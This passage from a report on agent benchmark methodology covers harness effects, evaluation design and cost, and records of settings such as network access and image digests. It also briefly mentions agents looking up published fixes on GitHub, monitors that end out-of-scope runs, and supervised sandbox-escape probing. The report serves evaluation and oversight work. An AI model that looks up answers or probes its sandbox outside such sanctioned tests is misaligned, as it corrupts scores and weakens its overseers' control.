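Repeating a run can also overturn a statistically significant result. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in three harnesses on 445 tasks. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points ($p = 0.024$, after correction for multiple comparisons). A team that had made only the second run would have reported a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

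### Experiments that cross models with harnesses

Several studies from 2026 ran multiple models in multiple harnesses, which is the design needed to measure interactions between model and harness. Their findings differ on how large these interactions are.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 30,000 existing attempts on nine benchmarks. It estimated how closely the model rankings from two harnesses match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The result ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had results from only two harnesses and the rest from three. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web, for example, runs from almost zero to 0.58.

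Adding tasks hardly helps when interactions are large. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance between models that persists across harnesses, $\sigma_I^2$ the variance from interactions between models and harnesses, and $h$ the number of harnesses tested. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of the model ranking approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_I^2/h}$$

Only testing more harnesses can reduce the interaction term. Hardy and colleagues have data on 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and they estimate that infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of the ranking on that benchmark only from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99.

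The researchers behind *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* also ran a small crossed experiment on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. They tried the four harnesses that come with it on 15 retail tasks, once per task:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| few-shot | 73.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% |
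| act | 66.7% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| react | 53.3% | 46.7% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o tied for first place with the act harness and came last with react. But the largest change for any model was four tasks, and none of the differences between a model's best and worst harness was statistically significant. When the researchers repeated Sonnet's tool-calling run, its score rose by two tasks, from 73.3% to 86.7%. The reversals in the table could easily be due to chance. The poor result of react is somewhat better evidence because it occurred with all three models.

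Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, used far more data. Their main comparison, from October 2026, covers three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks (72 configurations), with four attempts at every task. They gave all the harnesses the same tool permissions, resource budgets and stopping conditions. They also ran a fourth model, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, on the four benchmarks that don't require image input.

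On 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek scored 36.1% in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode, while MiniMax M3 scored 30.6% in Codex and 62.8% in OpenCode. Switching from Codex to OpenCode therefore lowered DeepSeek's score by 3.9 points and raised MiniMax's by 32.2, an interaction of about 36 points. With four attempts per task, a single lucky run is unlikely to have produced it.

With more than two models or harnesses, *When Agents Fail* measures the interaction for each pairing as

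$$\Delta_{m,h} = v_{m,h} - \bar v_m - \bar v_h + \bar v$$

Here $v_{m,h}$ is the result for model $m$ in harness $h$, $\bar v_m$ is the model's average over harnesses, $\bar v_h$ is the harness's average over models, and $\bar v$ is the overall average. A positive value means that the pair does better than expected from the model's and harness's averages. In the invented decompiler table, with tool sets in place of harnesses, the value is +3 for model B with the decompiler and for model A without it, and −3 for the other two pairs.

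The researchers applied this formula to the share of attempts that ended normally with something to grade, correct or not. For Kimi K2.7 in Codex, the value was −17.6 points on the SWE-bench tasks, +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, a test of long-context planning, and +0.1 over all six benchmarks. The fit between Kimi and Codex was poor on the SWE-bench tasks and good on LOCA-Bench, which a reader could not tell from the overall figure alone.

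Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, found another reversal with newer models, on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0:

| Model | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Treating the four scores as independent samples gives an interaction of 38 points with a standard error of about 12, which is hard to explain by chance. But 38 points is probably an overestimate, because it is the largest contrast between these two models among the four harnesses on which both were tested for these tasks.

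The transcripts suggest that part of the cause is the shell in Pi, which has no default time limit. If a command never finishes, the agent can wait on it until the agent's time runs out. Across Terminal-Bench and another benchmark, 34 runs in Pi ended with the agent stuck this way. Astra set its own limits on most shell commands in Pi. One tool's default setting can thus penalise a model for a habit that would be harmless elsewhere.

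Liu and Han's results are the main evidence that such effects are often small. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and compared task outcomes between pairs of runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed when the run was repeated unchanged, 13% when the harness changed and 26% when the model changed. No harness was consistently best, but some models showed large differences between harnesses. For example, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set of tasks.

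*Terminal Agents* reports significant differences among three harnesses in all four of its combinations of benchmark and model, though with only one run per task.

The choice of models, harnesses and benchmarks explains some of the disagreement. Another possible cause is the quality of the adapter that connects each harness to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. A crossed experiment with one bad adapter would show a large harness effect that ordinary users would never encounter.

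### From harnesses to tool sets

The methods work equally well for tool sets, since whatever the change to the setup, an evaluator can run the same tasks with and without it, repeat the runs, and test each model both ways. The effect of a tool set is also likely to depend on the model, because models differ in which programs they can use well and how they tend to work, as on the Bayesian network task.

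The effect sizes from harness comparisons don't carry over to tool sets, because changing the harness alters the prompt, memory, error handling and tools all at once. Some of the largest effects come from parts of the harness that have little to do with tools. OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the output limit, and 34 of its attempts with Qwen3.8-27B ended that way, of which 33 failed. OpenHands stops a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action, which ended 55 runs in *Finding the Right Fit*, 48 of them with Kimi K3.

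Small harness effects don't imply small tool effects. Liu and Han compared only harnesses that let the agent run commands, so their results can't show what happens without that ability. In Iordache's experiment, agents solved RSA tasks only when they could run Python.

Adding a tool differs from replacing a harness because the agent keeps everything it had before and can ignore the addition. If the score falls, the evaluator should look for a specific problem the tool caused, such as time lost on installations or a context window full of irrelevant output.

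An evaluator measuring the value of network access also has to keep published answers out of reach in both conditions. Liu and Han discarded their early runs after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the original fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. In Cursor's tests, such lookups affected the models' ranking.

### A design an evaluator could afford

A reasonable minimum is two models, two tool sets, 100 tasks and two runs of each combination, for a total of 800 attempts. The models should differ in origin or ability, since two versions of the same model may behave alike.

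The cost depends heavily on the tasks. Dhakal and colleagues paid $28 for one pass of Codex with GPT-5 through XBOW's 104 tasks, so eight passes would cost about $220. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Finding the Right Fit* reports $4.66 per task for GPT-6 Astra in Pi and $20.28 for Claude Opus 5. Splitting 800 attempts evenly between the two models would cost about $10,000 at those prices.

Suppose that 13% of outcomes change when the evaluator repeats a run and 20% change when the tool set changes. The standard error of a tool's effect on one model is then about 3.5 points, so this design would detect a 10-point effect, about the size of the Kali gain, four times in five. An interaction would have to be about 14 points to be detected as often, because its estimate combines the errors of two effects. The experiment could therefore easily miss the 12-point interaction in the invented table, and would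 need about 140 tasks to detect it reliably.

If more tasks are available, adding them is a better use of money than a second run of each task. Under the same assumptions, 200 tasks with one run each would detect an effect of about 9 points with the same 800 attempts. The evaluator should still repeat at least one combination to measure how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

Tasks that every model solves, or that none solves, make an evaluation more expensive but provide no information about the tool. An evaluator can remove them after a pilot run, preferably one with a different model so that luck in the pilot doesn't bias the main result. Choosing tasks because the tool seems likely to help is also legitimate, but the result then applies only to tasks of that kind.

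The evaluator should decide in advance which comparison matters most, because someone who tests 20 useless tools at the 5% level should expect one of them to appear to work. Alternating between the tool sets during the experiment also helps. If all the runs without the tool happen on Monday and all the runs with it on Friday, a busy server or a changed package could look like an effect of the tool.

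Finally, the evaluator should check in the transcripts that agents used the tool. In one version of the trade-records benchmark, the only decision left to the model was whether to retry a failed request or skip it, and the models never skipped in 120 attempts. More runs could not have shown whether they would skip at the right time. Similarly, if agents never call an added decompiler, the experiment can't show how much it would help them. The evaluator should first find out whether the agents know the decompiler is there.

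## What to record so that results can be compared

CAISI's agents had internet access on SWE-bench Verified, while other evaluators' agents did not. CAISI noticed this only because those evaluators had posted their transcripts. Reporting network access beside each score would have made the difference obvious. Evaluators can differ just as easily on the harness, the image or the time limit, so a full record has to cover every choice that affects what the agent can do. It also needs the model's exact version and settings, and the versions of the tasks and grader, because repairs to either can change the score.

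### What each field settles

The record should include the actions the harness offers and the exact text that describes them to the model, because that text is often the only information the model has about an action before trying it. "A bash tool" can mean a new process for every command or a persistent session, with or without a time limit. The number of actions can matter too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from the software company Vercel in which an agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it had two tools instead of 15.

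The record needs the harness's exact version and configuration file as well as its name, because developers update their harnesses and users can change the settings. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a minimal configuration with one that compressed old context, retried failed calls and checked the model's work, GLM-5.1's score on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

Container images usually have a label, such as `ctf-env:latest`, but whoever controls the label can attach it to a different image later. A content hash avoids this problem because it is a short string computed from the data, and in practice any change to the data changes the string. Docker uses SHA-256 to hash each layer of files in the image, lists those hashes in a small file called a manifest, and hashes the manifest to produce a digest of 64 hexadecimal digits. A change to any layer therefore changes the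 digest. An evaluator who starts a container from `ctf-env@sha256:` followed by the 64 digits will get exactly that image or an error.

A digest sometimes refers to a list of images for different processor types, so the record should also name the processor type. Nobody can rebuild an image from its digest, so the evaluator has to keep the image too.

Two images can have different digests because of one file date or 100 extra programs, and a list of installed packages and their versions lets a reader tell which. The evaluator should produce this list inside the running container with commands such as `dpkg-query -W` and `pip freeze`, since a Dockerfile shows only what the builder asked for. Programs compiled or copied in by hand won't appear in either command's output and need a separate list.

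If the agent may install more software, the record should include the name of the registry and the date of its contents, because the same command can install something different a few months later.

"No internet access" is also ambiguous. An agent described this way may still reach a package server or the target of its attack. Blocking the container's network also does not affect a web search tool that runs on the model provider's servers. The record should therefore list every address the container can reach and every tool that runs outside it.

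The record should quote the stated rules word for word and describe how the evaluator enforces them. CAISI now puts rules in clearly labelled blocks, keeps hints out of them, and recommends that evaluators state every rule they intend to enforce and no others. The clearer prompts reduced false alarms in its automated transcript reviews. But evaluators using the same rules can still score a run differently. One of CAISI's newer rules for CVE-Bench requires the agent to use the vulnerability named in the task. If the agent crashes the target another way, CAISI counts the attempt as a failure, while an evaluator who relied on the automatic grader alone might count it as a success.

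The record needs to include both the guaranteed allocation and the limit for memory and processor time, because a container with room for short peaks can finish work that would crash a container without that room.

The record should define the time and token budgets as well as give their sizes. A two-hour limit may or may not include the time the model spends producing text. A token budget may cover only what the model writes, or also everything it rereads at each turn. In a run with hundreds of turns, including the reread text can make the total many times larger. The record should also state whether the grader still checks the agent's work when a budget runs out.

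Readers need to know the number of attempts at each task, how the evaluator combined them into a score, and which attempts were discarded or repeated. They also need to know how many setups the evaluator tried before choosing the one in the report. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop people from picking whichever harness gives the result they want.

Finally, transcripts let researchers answer questions that nobody thought of when the evaluation began. The SWE-bench project stores transcripts of leaderboard submissions, so when people discovered that agents could find fixes in the repository history, they could check how much this had affected existing results.

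### A completed record

The record below is for an invented evaluation with 120 CTF tasks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tasks and grader | Version 1.3 of both |
| Model | Model A, released 3 November 2026, high reasoning effort |
| Actions | Persistent bash session, 120 seconds per command, long output saved to a file; flag submission. Full descriptions attached |
| Harness | Version 2.4.1, configuration file attached |
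| Image | sha256:4f9a…c21e (full digest attached), 64-bit Intel/AMD |
| Installed software | 2,316 system packages, 148 Python packages and three programs built from source; list attached |
| Registry | Private mirror of PyPI and Kali's packages from 1 November 2026; agent may install anything on it |
| Reachable addresses | The task's server and the package mirror; no tools outside the container |
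| Rules | "Attack only the task server. Do not look for flags or write-ups." Confirmed violations count as failures |
| Processor and memory | 2 cores and 4 GB guaranteed; limits of 4 cores and 12 GB |
| Time | 2 hours per attempt, including the model's response time |
| Tokens | 3 million per attempt, counting only text the model writes |
| Attempts | 3 per task, averaged; 4 attempts repeated after server failures; no other setups tried |
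| Transcripts | All 360 stored, with times and a network log |
| Result | 189 of 360 attempts solved (52.5%) |

Suppose another team tests Model B, which succeeds in 171 of 360 attempts, or 47.5%. The team's record matches this one except for the model and the memory limit, which is 4 GB instead of 12 GB.

The scores still support a comparison of the two complete setups, which may be all that someone choosing between them needs. Allowing for chance, each score is also a lower bound on what its model can do with the best available tools. But the 5-point gap isn't good evidence that Model A is better, because Model B had less memory and a gap that small could be due to chance with only 120 tasks.

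If the transcripts show that 12 of Model B's failed attempts ended because the container ran out of memory, its score without those crashes would have been at most 183 of 360, or 50.8%, so crashes alone can't explain the whole gap. But more memory might also have let the agent use a different method in attempts that didn't crash, as happened in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment.

If Model B had scored clearly higher despite its tighter limit, the evaluator could have concluded that it was the better model at 12 GB too, assuming extra memory wouldn't have lowered its score. That assumption is safe for memory but not for package installation, which seems to have lowered one model's score in Iordache's experiment.

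The best solution is to rerun Model B with a 12 GB limit. That run differs from Model A's only in the model, and from Model B's earlier run only in the memory limit, so both comparisons are clean. Without the records, the teams wouldn't know they needed this run.

### Checking that the record is true

A complete record can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes security tests in which the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, although it did. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that provided the environments, neither knew that the connection was open. Anthropic found the mismatch in July 2026 by reviewing 141,006 runs. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts brought the number of affected evaluations to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481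 million transcripts to find four models*. One dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

Such a mismatch can distort scores as well as cause security problems. An agent that believes it is offline may never try an installation that would have worked. Its score then measures neither its performance with internet access nor its performance offline, because it had a connection it could have used but didn't notice.

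Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. An evaluator can test most fields of the record in a similar way:

| Setting | Test before the run | Check during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Compare the container's digest with the record | Log the digest whenever a container starts |
| Software | List the packages and start each important program | List the packages again when the agent stops |
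| Registry | Install a known package, then request one released after the mirror's date, which should fail | Log every download and failed request |
| Network | Connect to each allowed address and try several forbidden ones | Log all connections and raise an alarm for unexpected ones |
| Memory | Run one program that stays just below the limit and another that exceeds it | Record peak use and every program the system kills |
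| Time limit | Run a command that waits too long | Record why each attempt ended |
| Task | Run the reference solution | Run it again after the last attempt |

These tests have to run inside a container that the harness has started in the usual way, because a test from the evaluator's laptop doesn't show what the agent can reach. A failed connection is weak evidence by itself that access is blocked, since the test website may be down. The evaluator should check that the same test succeeds from a machine with open access, and should try IP addresses as well as website names.

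Testing a few containers can easily miss a fault that affects only some of them. If 2% of containers have an open connection, perhaps because one server has the wrong settings, the chance that 20 randomly chosen containers all pass is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

A network test takes only seconds, so it can run at the start of every attempt.

Anthropic now asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation and confirm that the tasks are solvable (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to have the model, under close supervision, examine the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated environment) for weaknesses and then try to get out. This can reveal routes that a fixed list of tests would miss. Anthropic also found misconfigured sandboxes in its internal evaluations, so the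 problem wasn't limited to one partner.

Anthropic wants a monitor to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during a run, and to end the run if the model goes beyond its permitted scope. The record should list these runs separately. Otherwise, a reader may mistake them for ordinary failures, and a model that triggers more false alarms will seem less capable.

Anthropic also recommends wording boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, the claim is false but the instruction still makes sense. Agents don't always follow instructions, so the evaluator also has to block the network and test the block.

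### Proposals for shared records

CAISI wants the developers of each benchmark to specify what agents should have, such as internet access, and which rules the prompt should contain. If the specification is public, other researchers can suggest changes when they find new loopholes. Such a specification would have prevented the SWE-bench mismatch with little effort, because one team would have made the decision once for everyone.

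Even with a specification, evaluators need to record what they did, because some will have good reasons to depart from it, for example to find out what a well-equipped attacker could do. The specification would still make their records much shorter, since they could cite its version and list only the differences.

CAISI's broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, also covers agents. It is voluntary and mainly addresses technical staff who run evaluations. CAISI released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. A final version doesn't appear to have replaced it. NIST's list of updates, which runs to December 2026, includes a newer draft on a different kind of evaluation but no final AI 800-2. This is weak evidence because the list also omits the January draft.

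According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft advises evaluators to document their settings, including the number of trials per task, and suggests reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals. The draft also warns that conditions in the task environment can cause variation that the statistical analysis doesn't capture, and it describes publishing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for meaningful safety evaluations of agents.

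The draft matters beyond the United States because other guidance relies on it. NAAIMES, a ten-member network of government AI institutes that includes the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, completed its first best practice document in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document does not cover agentic evaluations and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other sources for advice on harnesses and sandboxes (NAAIMES, 2026).

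Zhang and colleagues propose the most detailed record, a "Harness Card" whose seven parts cover execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. An evaluator would state, for example, how the harness shortens old messages, which errors it retries and when it stops. The card includes network access, time limits and lists of allowed actions, but not an image digest, a package list, a registry date or memory limits. Two runs with complete cards could therefore have used very different software.

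The card's main weakness is that evaluators can fill it in too vaguely. In the paper's short example, the entry for tools is just "task-relevant tools". Neither that example nor the longer specification of the experiment states whether agents had internet access, although the card is meant to record this. The experiment used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark where CAISI found its mismatch.

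To support their proposal, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harness configurations. Changing the configuration moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. They had chosen models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard, so the small differences between models aren't surprising.

They also report that the order of two models changed in six of nine comparisons between configurations. Those reversals are weak evidence. With 100 tasks and two runs of each combination, the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies a standard error of about 3.4 points for the difference between two scores. No gap between models was larger than 5 points, and two were only half a point. The gains from better configurations were larger and much more convincing, and are reason enough to disclose the harness.

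Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how much evaluators already disclose. They combined existing databases into a public tool covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic field needed to reproduce the result. The typical benchmark had entries in only 10.7% of its documentation fields. Where a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a result, developers supplied none of the basic fields and outside evaluators supplied 16.6%.

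These basic fields mostly cover the prompt and generation settings such as temperature and maximum output length. A result could include all of them without showing whether the agent had a network connection. The findings show that evaluators often omit even simple settings, but they don't measure how often evaluators omit details of the environment.

Evaluation Cards could still be a good place for those details, because the tool already flags differences in setup between organisations that report the same measure. At present, it rarely has anything to compare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. If the record included the network setting, the tool could automatically flag a mismatch like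 CAISI's.

These proposals work best together because the benchmark's developers can set the defaults, the harness can save each run's settings, and a shared database lets evaluators compare them. None of the proposals requires enough detail about the image and the package registry, so evaluators have to add that detail themselves.

### Cost, secrecy and published solutions

Evaluators may object that another form takes time and that few people will read it. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, so their tool extracts information from existing sources and accepts incomplete records. But the tool can't extract a memory limit that nobody published. It would be better for the harness to write the record, since it or the system that runs the containers already has nearly all the settings. The evaluator would then have to add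 little more than the enforcement policy and the reasons for discarding any runs.

Most evaluations also need little storage. If each of the 360 transcripts in the invented evaluation takes up 5 MB, the total is 1.8 GB, much less than a Kali system with the default tools takes up. Reading the transcripts takes more work than storing them. CAISI says that reviewing them all by hand can take too long, and recommends using AI models to select the ones that people should check. An evaluator who can't do even that should still keep the transcripts, because someone may later have a specific question that a simple text search can answer.

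Secrecy is a more serious objection. A company that has spent a year improving its harness may not want competitors to see how it works. Zhang and colleagues expect companies to keep competing on their harnesses, so full disclosure is unlikely to become universal. CAISI replies that evaluators who can't publish transcripts can still publish the configuration and explain how they checked for cheating. Many fields, such as the time limit and the reachable addresses, reveal almost nothing of commercial value.

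An independent auditor can examine the records a company keeps confidential. Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts for an investigation of the network mismatch, including transcripts from outside the period in which it occurred. A company can also publish a hash of its confidential record on the day it announces a score. An auditor who later receives the record can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it since, although the record may have been inaccurate from the start. If a company discloses neither its harness nor any audit, readers can treat the score as a claim about its product but not as a fair comparison of models.

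The risk of exposing solutions comes mainly from transcripts. A successful CTF transcript contains the flag and usually every step needed to find it. Once it is public, later models may learn it in training and agents may find it online. Settings are much safer to publish, with occasional exceptions. For instance, if one task's image contains an obscure decoding program, the package list may reveal the intended method.

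CAISI's automated reviewers found unintended solutions more reliably when they had the intended ones. CAISI therefore suggests that benchmark developers distribute intended solutions in a standard format, but only on request or with protection against automated copying. It also suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

In the hypothetical evaluation, the evaluator could publish the full settings record, the result for each numbered task and the transcripts for 20 of the 120 tasks. Approved researchers could see the other transcripts on request. The 20 published tasks would gradually become less useful for testing new models, so the evaluator would need to replace them in the next version.
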